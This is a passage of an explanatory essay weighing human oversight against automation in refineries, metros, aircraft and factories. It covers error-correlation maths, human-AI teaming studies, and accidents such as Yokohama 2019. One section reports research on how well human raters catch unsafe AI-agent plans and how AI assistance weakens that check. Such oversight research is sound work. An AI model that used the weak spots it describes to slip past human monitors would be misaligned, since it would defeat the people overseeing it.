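The operators object 20,880 times, and about 4% of their objections are correct. They make about 22 needless blocks for each error they catch, so they help only if a missed error costs, on average, over 22 times as much as a needless block. If a needless block loses US$500 of profit, a missed error must cost more than about US$11,100 for the operators to help. A damaged furnace would cost far more than that, but a slightly off-grade batch might not.

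In this example, the operators would gain more from blocking fewer correct changes than from catching more errors. Catching every error would lower the ratio only from 22 to 20, but blocking 0.5% of the correct changes instead of 2% would lower it to less than 6. Improving the program raises the ratio. If it got only 1 change in 10,000 wrong and the operators behaved as before, a missed error would have to do 222 times as much harm as a needless block for the operators to be worth having. A software upgrade could therefore make previously useful operators do more harm than good, unless the remaining errors were much worse than the old ones.

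The test should also count harm as averted by the operators only if nothing else would have prevented it. If an automatic trip would have dealt with 800 of the 900 errors they caught, they averted harm from only 100, and the ratio rises to about 200.

Real figures are scarce, partly because few organisations record the correct actions that people blocked. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports some from an experiment that gave 416 paid raters and several AI models the same 3,957 questions. Many of the questions were about overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. The raters' most common answer was right and that of Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%.

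Always replacing the model's answer with the raters' would have lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 62.5%. It would still have been worthwhile if the errors the raters corrected were, on average, more than 1.2 times as harmful as the ones they introduced. This ratio is much lower than 22 because the model was wrong about a third of the time. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose questions that AI models found hard, and a refinery would not keep a controller with that error rate.

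### Mistakes that both make

How much a human check helps depends on how often the person catches the program's errors. Managers often justify the check by multiplying failure rates, so that a program that fails on 1% of actions and a person who fails on 10% would fail together on 0.1%. This calculation assumes that the person is as likely to catch the program's errors as any others. If the person misses 60% of the program's errors because both rely on the same data, the joint failure rate is 0.6%, six times higher.

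Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use a general formula for this. With failure rates a and b, and a correlation r between the two sets of failures:

joint failure rate = a × b + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

A correlation of only about 0.17 between the person's failures and the program's is enough to produce a joint failure rate of 0.6%. With failure rates of 1% and 10%, the highest possible correlation is about 0.30, so 0.17 is more than half the maximum. At the maximum, the person misses every one of the program's errors.

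Shi and colleagues measured correlations of about 0.41 between the errors of people and models. The raters and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with the roughly 13% expected if their errors had been independent. The errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini were more strongly correlated, at 0.60, so a person was a more independent check on either model than the other model was.

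*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5. The correlation between their errors was 0.96 for questions about future events and 0.22 for the results of social science experiments. Some of this correlation is probably unavoidable, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Compared with the best use of the human forecast alone, the best cautious combination of the two forecasts reduced the error by about 3% for the experiments and hardly at all for the events.

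Byun and Wilder also worked out when someone who doesn't know how good an AI is can be sure of gaining from it. If the AI's errors tend to go the opposite way from the person's, giving its forecast a small weight is guaranteed to help, as long as the forecast has some minimum connection to the truth. If the errors tend to go the same way, the guarantee holds only when the AI is accurate enough, or the person inaccurate enough, to make up for this. They tried to reduce the overlap in errors by instructing the AI to reason differently. Asking it to be contrarian made the correlation between its errors and people's negative for the social science experiments, but none of the other instructions did so on either set of questions.

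People can also treat a program's agreement as independent confirmation when both have relied on the same evidence. An operator may feel surer because the program agrees, even if both are relying on the same faulty sensor. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect, in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, when the person and the AI share little information, the person with AI advice does best until the AI becomes good enough to do better alone. When they share more, advice from a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and when they share a great deal, a person with AI advice is never the best option.

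This mathematical result assumes that people keep counting shared evidence twice. Even so, it seems reasonable to conclude from it that an operator with information the program lacks, such as which crude oil has just arrived, is more useful than one who rereads the program's inputs.

### Experiments on people working with AI

The most widely cited evidence on how people and algorithms perform together is a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

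| Experiments included | Pair compared with the better of the two alone (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |
| AI better than the person alone | −0.54 |
| Person better than the AI alone | +0.46 |

One team of researchers used the same experimental design on different tasks, and their results help explain the last two rows. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and the AI scored 73%. Together they scored 69%, which was better than the people alone but worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

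The −0.54 is the most relevant figure for most industrial control, because companies usually automate a decision after the algorithm has become better at it than people. The average of −0.23 probably exaggerates the loss a little, because it compares each pair with whichever of the two did better alone, and that one may have done better partly by chance. A manager has to choose between them before seeing the results.

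The experiments also differ from control rooms. In over 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's advice and then made the final decision, which resembles approving an algorithm's decisions but not watching it run, taking over from it or stopping it. The researchers measured ordinary accuracy or quality, so a pair could score worse on average and still prevent an error that would have wrecked a plant. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces harm. They list three ways to do this, each more demanding than the last: taking over when the AI fails, catching its errors, and performing better together than either could alone, which is the only one the meta-analysis tests.

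The pattern was similar in 2026, although the models were much stronger. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 results included the AI working alone, and in those the pair did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. This doesn't establish that pairing has become less effective since 2024, because the margins of error overlap and the loss shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments.

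AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the new analysis, and its human authors checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which means many of the models in them were probably well behind the best available by October 2026.

Pairs did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had divided the work in advance, too few to establish a benefit. The 2026 analysis found a significant benefit, but it tested many such factors and the paper describes these comparisons as exploratory. The finding fits the results on shared errors, since a person who does a different part of the job has less opportunity to repeat the machine's mistakes.

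Shi and colleagues found that help from an AI can make a person's judgement less independent. When raters chose from up to three answers suggested by Sonnet, their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. A second method, in which Gemini divided the question into parts and filled in most of the answers, raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but caused a similar fall on the questions Gemini got wrong. Raters recognised 89.7% of unsafe detailed plans without help, and 81.2% or 84.9% with it, depending on the method.

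Shi and colleagues did not design these comparisons to prove cause and effect, but the results resemble the automation bias that earlier researchers found in simulated cockpits. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would miss the problem, because the raters agreed with the models more often both when the models were right and when they were wrong.

Software could instead choose between the person's answer and the model's after both have answered. A perfect chooser between Sonnet and the unaided raters would have reached 78.0%, nearly 13 points above Sonnet alone, because the raters were right in some cases where Sonnet was wrong. But Shi and colleagues found no dependable way to choose. The choosers they built, which relied mostly on how confident each side was, averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

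### Failures that designers did not foresee

Defenders of human control can reasonably answer that these experiments leave out what people do best, which is to handle problems that nobody has thought of, such as a new kind of failure in an aircraft. Researchers can't test this skill with questions whose right answers they have to know in advance.

*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) argues that people constantly fill the gaps between work as designers imagine it and work as it happens. It cites a study of heart operations in which staff had to rearrange a new monitoring display before every procedure to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They came to call the rearranged display the "normal" screen. The paper's conclusion that no system could function without such adaptability is too strong, since a water-tank controller can run for months without any, but it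 is more convincing for hospitals and aircraft.

On 4 November 2010 an engine on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 carrying 469 people, broke apart about 7,000 feet above Batam Island in Indonesia. A badly made oil pipe had cracked and started a fire, and a turbine disc then burst, according to *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013), the final report of the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator. Debris damaged the wing and many of the aircraft's systems. The pilots spent about 50 minutes working through the warning messages. Their landing software at first failed to calculate a landing distance. The runway was dry, so they removed the inputs for a wet one, and the software then calculated that the aircraft could stop with 100 metres to spare. They landed safely in Singapore.

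The pilots of US Airways flight 1549 had far less time. On 15 January 2009, their Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese about two minutes after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later. All 155 people on board survived, five of them with serious injuries, according to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds*.

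The airline's checklist for losing both engines was written for an aircraft at cruising height, and the crew had no time to finish it. The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, before the checklist called for it, which kept the aircraft's electrical supply and its automatic protection against stalling working. The rescue therefore depended partly on the computers. It also depended on the forward slide-rafts, without which many of the 64 people in them would probably have ended up in the water (NTSB, 2010).

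Although such emergencies are rare, pilots often deal with smaller failures. In 2013 a working group of American regulators and airline representatives reported that pilots dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about one flight in five, based on data from observers who sat in cockpits on normal flights. In 2019 NASA researchers led by Jon Holbrook applied this rate to ten years of jet airline traffic, about 244 million flights. That gives roughly 49 million malfunctions, compared with about 310 accidents to which human error contributed, or about 157,000 malfunctions per such accident.

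### Counting rescues against accidents

The ratio of 157,000 to one compares very different events. Many malfunctions are minor, such as a failed sensor with a working spare, and would have caused no accident if the pilots had done nothing. But even if pilots caused all 310 accidents, they would have prevented more than they caused as long as more than one in every 157,000 malfunctions would have ended in an accident without their intervention.

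That is a low standard, and pilots on today's airliners very probably meet it, because designers built these aircraft assuming that somebody would respond. Meeting it doesn't show whether pilots would improve an aircraft built to fly without them. Software on such an aircraft would handle many of the 49 million malfunctions, but new kinds of failure would appear that no pilot has yet had to deal with.

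Investigators also record accidents far more fully than rescues. The crew who flew the Lion Air 737 MAX on the evening before it crashed saved everyone on board, but their maintenance report left out how they had done it. Without the next day's crash, few people would have heard of their flight. If most rescues go unrecorded like this, accident reports make people look worse than they are. Famous rescues can make people look better than they are, because they are cases in which people did unusually well. Qantas 32 had five pilots in the cockpit, including two senior captains who were there to assess others, so it is weak evidence of how a normal crew would have coped.

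It is harder to judge whether automation could have managed the same rescues. The aviation safety reference SKYbrary's *A320, vicinity LaGuardia New York USA, 2009* says flight 1549 had no viable alternative to the river. MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) reports that the NTSB's tests showed a return to LaGuardia was possible, and that Airbus agreed it was technically feasible but thought the pilots had decided correctly. The two accounts differ mainly in how much time they allow for the decision. Simulator pilots who turned back immediately could reach a runway, but an attempt failed when it included a 35-second delay for the time a real crew would need to understand the problem and decide.

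A computer might not have needed those 35 seconds, but in 2009 no airliner had a system that could choose where to land without engine power. A wrong choice would have brought the aircraft down in a densely populated city. The captain's decision was good partly because the river would still have been a reasonable option if he had misjudged the glide.

Qantas 32 is a better case for people, since the crew dealt with damage to many systems at once, and an automatic pilot would have had to work with whatever sensors and wiring remained. Rolls-Royce, which made the engine, then added software that should prevent a repeat by shutting the engine down before the disc can spin fast enough to burst. Each time engineers automate the response to an unforeseen failure, they leave fewer for people to handle, but nobody knows how many more there are.

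### Data that would settle the comparison

Applying the test to a real plant or fleet requires counting errors caught, errors missed, correct actions blocked and correct actions allowed. Missed errors are the hardest to find. In the refinery example, the operators allow about 979,000 changes, of which 100 are wrong. An auditor checking them at random would have to examine about 98,000 to find ten errors. It would take less work to insert known errors in a simulator, on ordinary shifts and without warning, and count how many the operators stop. The simulator could also run the changes they blocked to calculate whether those would have done harm.

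Where a mistake can do only limited damage, a company can test an algorithm with and without human approval. A refinery could randomly choose weeks in which operators approve small set-point changes and weeks in which the program makes them alone, with the automatic trips active throughout. Comparing profit, product quality and the number of trips would show what the approvals add. The same crews should work both kinds of week, and the trial should last long enough to include some changes of crude oil, when the operators are most likely to have knowledge the program lacks.

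Airlines can't experiment like this with passengers, and crashes are too rare for a count of them to be useful. To show with 95% confidence that aircraft without pilots crash less than once in 10 million flights, they would have to make about 30 million flights without a crash. That is more than a year of the world's jet traffic at the rate in the NASA figures.

A faster method would be to take a random sample of malfunctions from all flights and replay each one in a simulator, once with the proposed automation and several times with different crews. A sample drawn from accident reports would include too many human failures, and one drawn from famous rescues would include too few. Replays can't include failures that have never happened, but engineers from outside the design team could invent some and keep them secret until the test, which would at least prevent both the crews and the software's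 designers from preparing for them.

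## Running trains, plants and aircraft with fewer people or none

The first fully automated metro line opened in Kobe, Japan, in 1981, according to Rail UK. Its trains had no drivers, but people still worked in the control room, the stations, the depot and the offices where engineers designed the equipment. When a driver is removed, most of the job moves to one of these places. The risk is that nobody takes over some part of it, which is how an unattended train in Yokohama left a station in the wrong direction in 2019.

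### Driverless metros

At the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one metro line running without staff on board, compared with 13 in 2000. These lines made up 2,279 kilometres, or 11% of the world's metro length, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) from UITP, the international association for public transport. Much of the growth is recent and in Asia. Five years earlier, UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) counted only 1,026 kilometres. Gulf News' *List* ranks Riyadh's six lines, at 176 kilometres, as the longest driverless network in 2025.

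The total length of driverless metro lines depends on how they are counted. Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* cites a study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger that put the total at 1,686 kilometres in 2023. The study's forecast of more than 3,400 kilometres by 2030 adds about 50 projects already under way, so it assumes that nearly all of them will finish on time.

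| Driver's task | What replaces the driver | People still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping clear of people on the track | Platform doors, fences, intrusion detectors | Staff who check alarms and clear the track |
| Accelerating and braking | Automatic driving and protection | Engineers who design and test them |
| Closing the doors safely | Door sensors and cameras | Station staff and controllers |
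| Dealing with a fault | Remote commands and resets | Controllers and mobile technicians |
| Helping passengers | Intercoms and cameras | Controllers and station staff |

Platform doors, which keep people off the track, do the most to replace a driver watching the line ahead. According to older UITP figures in International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*, 85% of stations on automated lines had them. Only 14% of the stations opened since 2006 had intrusion detection, which stops the train after someone has got onto the track. Vancouver's older lines rely on detectors, which cost less to fit but can also stop trains for harmless objects.

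A driver might also notice smoke, water on the track or a strange noise. A controller sees only what the cameras cover and the conditions that the sensors were installed to detect. In 2021 an earthquake derailed an unattended train in the Tokyo area. Someone standing beside the train would have seen that it had left the track, but about ten minutes later a dispatcher switched the power back on to bring it to the next station by remote control. The current caused sparks and smoke under the train's floor.

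In 2015, Judith Cohen and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that removing staff from metro trains might cut a line's workforce by 30% to 70%. Their limited data suggested that automated lines were also more reliable.

It is hard to say how much of that reliability comes from removing the driver. Unattended lines also tend to have newer track, trains and signalling, and their platform doors would make a driven line safer too. Paris converted its line 1, which opened in 1900, to unattended running by the end of 2012, but added platform doors and new trains in the same project. A fairer comparison would match unattended lines with driven lines of similar age that also have platform doors, then count injuries per million journeys and long delays per million kilometres.

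### Yokohama and Kuala Lumpur

On the evening of 1 June 2019, an unattended train with 25 passengers set off in the wrong direction from the Shin-Sugita terminus of Yokohama's Seaside Line. It hit the buffer at the end of the track about eight seconds later at 25 km/h, injuring 17 passengers, 12 of them seriously. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) traces the accident to one broken wire.

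Two wires carried the direction command to the motors, one for each direction. The outbound wire had probably been touching a steel edge since the manufacturer installed it, and vibration wore through the insulation. The wire broke within the hour before the accident, during an outbound trip. The motor controllers stored the last direction they had received, so the train carried on to the other end of the line. It then came back to Shin-Sugita using the inbound wire. When the control system ordered it outbound again, the command didn't get through, and the motors ran in the stored direction, which was now inbound.

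The ground equipment checked the direction before departure and received an "outbound" signal from the train. But that signal came from a different circuit, the one that selected the active driving desk. A separate function for detecting backward movement compared the train's movement with the direction command, so it did nothing when there was no command. Its supplier had based it on ordinary trains, where it was meant to catch a train rolling back on a slope. The overrun protection depended on an antenna near the far end of the train, which reached the protected section at about the moment of impact.

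Two dispatchers were monitoring the line. They received no alarm before the train left, and learned of the accident from an emergency-brake message, a passenger's call and station staff.

A driver would have had a fair chance of stopping the train before it hit the buffer, which was about 24.5 metres away. If the train accelerated and braked at 1 m/s², it would travel t²/2 metres in the t seconds before the driver braked, and another t²/2 metres while stopping. The driver would therefore have had just under five seconds to react, minus the time the brakes took to apply. Someone expecting to move forwards would probably notice moving backwards sooner than that.

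The Board pointed out that crews on ordinary trains are there to notice such things and brake, whereas an unattended system has to detect them itself. The companies involved hadn't agreed who was responsible for making sure it did. The railway thought it had asked the train manufacturer to lead the design. The manufacturer said it couldn't understand all the functions of the automatic driving system, and that equipment suppliers had withheld some information as trade secrets.

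Afterwards, the railway changed the circuit so that the direction reply came from the wires that commanded the motors. The motors could no longer run without a direction command, and the emergency brake applied if the train moved without one. These changes gave the automation a task that a driver would have done. The accident also showed how much the railway still depended on nearby staff. Station workers boarded within about three minutes, but there were too few of them to keep track of all the injured.

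On Kuala Lumpur's Kelana Jaya line, a train stopped safely when its automation failed, but a collision happened during the recovery. One of the train's two control computers failed at 6.26 p.m. on 24 May 2021, according to the Selangor Journal. Staff emptied the train and sent it towards the depot under the control of the second computer. That computer failed at 8.13 p.m., and the train stopped in a tunnel between two stations.

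A driver went to reset the computers and drive the train manually to a station where it could rejoin automatic operation, but he drove it the wrong way. The control centre had been holding another train, with 213 passengers, at the station behind. The centre lifted the protection and released that train without confirming that the first one was clear, and the two collided. Mohsen (2021), in *Communication breakdown led to LRT crash, probe concludes*, reports that the driver did not radio the numbers of the track sections he was passing, which would have revealed his direction, and that the controllers did not ask for them. The numbers may have been hard to read in the tunnel.

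In both cities, a train moved in one direction while the control system or its staff took it to be going in the other. In Yokohama the confirmation came from the wrong circuit, and in Kuala Lumpur nobody obtained one. Putting a person in the cab does not by itself solve this. The Malaysian driver was doing a rarely needed task in a dark tunnel with poor radio reception, on a line where trains normally drove themselves. He was in much the same position as Bainbridge's operator, who has to take over only when something has already gone wrong.

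The official explanation has changed. The day after the collision, the transport minister blamed the driver's negligence, according to The Star's *LRT train mishap* (2021). In June 2021 an inquiry described failures by the driver and the control centre, and its chairman said the trains' maintenance had been in order. In April 2026 the transport agency upheld a fine of RM100,000 against the operator, Rapid Rail, for poor maintenance. The agency said the "limb rail" was unreadable in both directions, in a statement quoted in Malay Mail's *Land Public Transport Agency upholds RM100,000 fine against Rapid Rail* (2026). If this refers to the markings the driver needed to find his position, his mistake is much easier to understand.

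Even the number of injured is uncertain. Malay Mail gives 65, Mohsen says 64 people went to hospital, and Free Malaysia Today's *Apad upholds RM100,000 compound on Rapid Rail over 2021 LRT crash* (2026) counts all 213 passengers as injured, 47 of them seriously.

The operator's parent company said that poor radio signals and pressure from delays had led the driver and the control centre to abandon procedures they had at first followed. Free Malaysia Today's *Poor signal, delays pushed LRT driver to ignore SOPs* (2021) reports that the company responded by putting two people on every train driven by hand in the tunnels, requiring them and the control centre to confirm the direction, limiting such trains to 20 km/h, and starting weekly emergency exercises. At 20 km/h, a train that brakes at 1 m/s² stops in about 15 metres. The limit doesn't slow an automatic train coming the other way, so the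 company also added buffer zones that make other trains stop further from a faulty one.

### A learned controller at a chemical plant

The learned controller at ENEOS Materials runs a distillation column at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from other hydrocarbons. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* explains that changes in temperature, feed and heat affect both product quality and energy use.

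The controller uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, receives a score for the results and learns to favour actions that score well. Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, developed the algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The controller first ran the column for 35 days, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Yokogawa’s AI Is adopted at ENEOS Materials chemical plant*. ENEOS adopted it in March 2023 after a trial of almost a year, and the companies called this the first official adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant. It is still in routine use, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*.

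Letting such a program learn by trial and error on a live column full of flammable gas would be too dangerous. The companies said that in the first trial, the program learned in a simulator, and engineers checked it against past operating data before connecting it. The plant's existing control system stayed in place, so the program could choose settings for only one part of the plant, within limits engineers had set.

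In a joint announcement, the companies claim that the project cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40% and eliminated off-grade product (Yokogawa, 2023). Both have a reason to present it favourably, and Yokogawa also sponsored Control Global's coverage. No independent measurement seems to be public.

The comparison was with manual control, because this part of the plant had been hard to automate. It doesn't show how a learned controller compares with a well-tuned conventional one. Suppose, using invented figures, that operators used 10 tonnes of steam an hour and the learned controller used 6. If model predictive control would have used 7, learning accounted for only one of the four tonnes saved.

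The plant still needed people in the control room. Operators stopped making one set of adjustments, but they and the engineers still had to supervise the rest of the plant, maintain the sensors and decide whether the controller remained suitable after equipment changed. A year of operation is good evidence that the controller copes with changes of season and ordinary variations in feed, but weaker evidence about how it would handle a failure that didn't occur that year.

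### One pilot in the cockpit

Most airline flights now have two people in the cockpit instead of three, because automation took over the flight engineer's work. Very long flights still carry three or four pilots so that they can take turns resting while two stay at the controls. Some manufacturers have proposed leaving only one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests, which European regulators call "extended minimum-crew operations". Flying with one pilot from take-off to landing is a separate and more distant proposal.

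In 2021 Reuters reported that Airbus and Cathay Pacific were working on flying the A350 with one pilot during the cruise, possibly from 2025. Dassault designed its Falcon 10X business jet with a similar arrangement in mind. Supporters argue that the cruise is usually quiet, that better automation could handle the first minutes of an emergency, and that proper rest would leave pilots more alert for the landing.

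The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, campaigned against the idea under the slogan "One means none". Its members have jobs to protect, but their argument is serious. A lone pilot can fall ill, fall asleep or make a mistake that nobody else is there to catch, and can't easily leave to use the toilet.

In February 2024 the co-pilot of a Lufthansa A321 lost consciousness while the captain was out of the cockpit. Spanish investigators found that the aircraft flew for about ten minutes with nobody in control. The autopilot kept it stable until the captain got back in and diverted to Madrid, but the aircraft still needed a second pilot to land it.

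If an airline made 100 twelve-hour flights a day, and on each one the two pilots took turns flying alone for a total of eight hours, its pilots would spend 292,000 hours a year alone at the controls. If a pilot became incapacitated once in 500,000 hours, the airline would have an aircraft with no fit pilot at the controls about once every 20 months. The resting pilot would then have to wake up, reach the cockpit and understand the situation, perhaps with as little time as the captain of Air France 447 had.

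Air France flight 447 crashed even though two pilots were at the controls. One of them did ask the other to descend, whereas a lone pilot would have had no one to object to what they were doing.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The researchers concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpit designs, they could not sufficiently demonstrate that flying with one pilot during cruise would be as safe as flying with two. The unresolved problems included incapacitation, tiredness, grogginess after waking and the loss of cross-checking between pilots. They considered flying with one pilot for the whole flight further from feasible.

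This doesn't prove that one-pilot cruising would be more dangerous. But those who want to remove a safeguard should have to show that its replacement works, particularly when passengers can't judge the risk. EASA turned to studying whether "smart cockpit" technology could improve safety with two pilots. In late 2026, large airliners in Europe and the United States still flew with at least two pilots.

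One possible replacement is a Garmin system for small aircraft that can take over if the pilot collapses, choose an airport, announce its plans by radio and land. In December 2025 it landed a Beechcraft King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure, apparently its first full use in a real emergency. The two pilots aboard were conscious and let it continue. A similar system could land a one-pilot airliner, but it would also have to work when the emergency had damaged the aircraft's sensors or controls, as on Qantas flight 32.

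### Factories without people on the floor

Many machine shops run unattended overnight. During the day, workers load blocks of metal, install fresh cutting tools and check the program. At night, the machine tracks how long each tool has been cutting, replaces worn ones and measures the finished parts. If a measurement is outside the allowed range, the machine stops until morning.

Suppose an unattended machine makes a part every 20 minutes for 16 hours, or 48 in a night (invented figures), and a tool breaks after five hours. If the machine detects the break and stops, the shop loses the 33 parts it could still have made. If the machine carries on, the shop may have 33 ruined parts and perhaps a damaged machine. Which of these happens depends largely on the limits the staff chose before they left.

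The usual example of a "lights-out" factory is run by FANUC, a Japanese robot maker. It has used robots to make parts for other robots since the early 2000s, reportedly for up to a month without supervision. FANUC is one of the few manufacturers that design the robots, the parts and the factory, so it can change a part to make it easier for a machine to hold.

Tesla tried to extend automation to work that varies more. It aimed to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017 at its factory in Fremont, California, which Toyota and General Motors had reopened in 1984. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had argued that people on the line would limit production to human speed. In early April 2018 the factory was making about 2,000 a week.

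Tesla removed a complicated network of conveyors that had failed to deliver parts properly. A robot for placing fibreglass mats on battery packs kept failing because it had trouble picking up soft material. Staff tested the mats and found that the cars didn't need them. Musk wrote that "Humans are underrated" and called excessive automation his own mistake.

Tesla brought in more workers and built another assembly line in a large tent. It reached about 5,000 cars a week at the end of June. The company changed too many things at once to measure the effect of the added workers alone, and it kept its many robots for welding and painting. Those robots work on rigid metal that arrives in the same position each time. Final assembly involves cables, trim and soft materials, which bend or arrive slightly out of place, and people can adjust their grip without a new program.

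### Why organisations remove people

Saving on wages is the obvious incentive, since keeping one train in service takes several drivers. A hypothetical metro with 20 trains in service for 20 hours a day runs 146,000 train-hours a year. If each driver spends 1,000 hours a year driving, the line needs 146 drivers, and running 30 trains would take 73 more. Without drivers, the operator would pay only for the extra trains, power and maintenance, which makes frequent off-peak service more affordable.

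Running trains without drivers affects more than staff costs. When a crowd leaves a football match, an automated line can add a train without having to find an available driver. Automation also gives managers an advantage in labour disputes. During the Paris transport strikes of December 2019, the two driverless lines kept running while much of the network closed. A city may welcome that, but drivers' unions have good reason to see it as a loss of bargaining power.

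An operator converting a line also has to pay for new signalling, new or heavily modified trains and protection at the platforms. UITP estimated, in the International Railway Journal article, that an operator could recover the investment within a decade if it did the work when the old equipment needed replacing. RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a paper by a company that runs metros, acknowledges that greater connectivity exposes lines to more cyber threats. Some of the money saved on drivers therefore has to be spent on technicians and security staff.

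For the airline with 100 long flights a day, removing one pilot from each would save 438,000 pilot-hours a year. At 800 hours per pilot, that is about 550 pilots. If each costs US$250,000 a year, the airline would save about US$137 million, or US$12.50 a ticket with 300 passengers per flight. The total is large for an airline, but US$12.50 is probably a modest saving to a passenger deciding whether to accept the extra risk.

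Competition on speed can force trading firms to stop having people approve orders. Metros and factories face less of this pressure. Tesla's managers also wanted speed, but they controlled the pace of their own line and could bring people back when automation slowed it down.

### Where removal works

Driverless metros, the ENEOS column and overnight machining all operate in surroundings that prevent most unexpected events. Platform doors separate passengers from trains, pipes contain the chemicals, and an enclosure keeps people away from the cutter. These preparations account for much of what looks like clever automation. Success on a sealed metro line is therefore weak evidence that driverless trains would work on an ordinary railway with level crossings, livestock and fallen trees.

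The surroundings also limit the events that designers must plan for. A metro train can start, stop, open its doors or fail in a large but fairly stable number of ways, while an airliner may have to deal with changing weather, other aircraft, ill passengers and unfamiliar airports, sometimes at once. Trains and machine tools can also usually reach a safe state within seconds, far sooner than a distillation column or an aircraft.

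Running trains a long way gives less protection against faults than it seems to. The train in Yokohama had already covered about 522,000 kilometres, and the railway had 16 trains of that type by 2014. If the others had run about as far, the fleet had covered some 8 million kilometres. Very little of that running would have tested how a train behaved after an outbound wire broke. Engineers could have tested this directly by disconnecting the wire on a parked train, with clear track in both directions, and ordering the train to depart.

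## Responsibility, and what the law asks of the person in the loop

Accountability is one reason besides safety to keep a person in a decision loop. Some people want a driver on the train because a driver can answer for what the train does, and would want one even if driverless trains had just as few accidents. Lawmakers often mix such reasons with safety. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) found in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers rarely specify what the person is for, which makes it impossible to tell whether a rule has worked. The paper lists nine possible roles.

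| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias and results that don't suit the situation |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people it affects |
| Accountability | Bear the liability or blame |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk |
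| Friction | Slow the system down |
| Warm body | Keep a job |
| Interface | Help users deal with the system |

The five jobs in industrial control fall almost entirely under the first two roles, which are worthless unless the person improves the results. The value of most of the other roles doesn't depend on whether the person does so.

### Answering, deciding and reassuring

Aviation law gives the clearest example of someone who has to answer for a machine. Under US rules, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the aircraft's operation. Holding the pilot responsible is fair as long as the pilot really has that authority. But a person can answer for a decision without being there when the machine makes it. The engineer who set a furnace's limits last year can explain them to an inquiry, and so can the manager who approved them. The wish for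 accountability is therefore a good reason to name a responsible person, but a weak reason to have that person monitor the machine as it runs.

A second reason is that some decisions belong to particular people, even if a machine would make them better. When an electricity grid is short of power, for example, someone has to decide which districts lose their supply. Residents might accept that choice from an accountable public body but not from an optimising program. Crootof and colleagues describe a related argument, that a machine's judgment reduces a person to their data. That argument is more persuasive for prison sentences than for industrial decisions such as setting a furnace's temperature. In industrial control, the right to decide is mostly about how much risk to accept and who bears it, and people can exercise that right in advance by setting the machine's limits.

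The third reason is public acceptance. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw a decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more. But a person can reassure the public without being able to do anything. An airline could fill a pilotless aircraft by seating someone in uniform at the front, but passengers would probably feel deceived if they knew the controls were disconnected.

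These reasons can also conflict with safety. Crootof and colleagues note that keeping lorry drivers to save their jobs could mean more accidents if automated lorries were safer. Friction is an unusual reason to involve a person, because the person helps just by being slow. They suggest that regulators could slow high-frequency trading by requiring human approval of each trade. If a supervisor took five seconds over each of Knight Capital's 4 million trades, approving them all would take about 231 days nonstop. That would end this kind of trading, which may be the aim, but a compulsory delay would slow it without anyone having to approve the trades.

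### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that an operator can protect a machine's reputation much as the front of a car protects the people inside by folding up in a crash. The nearest person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Elish expects this mainly after well-publicised accidents, and not in every automated system. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered none. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and the blame went to the manufacturer.

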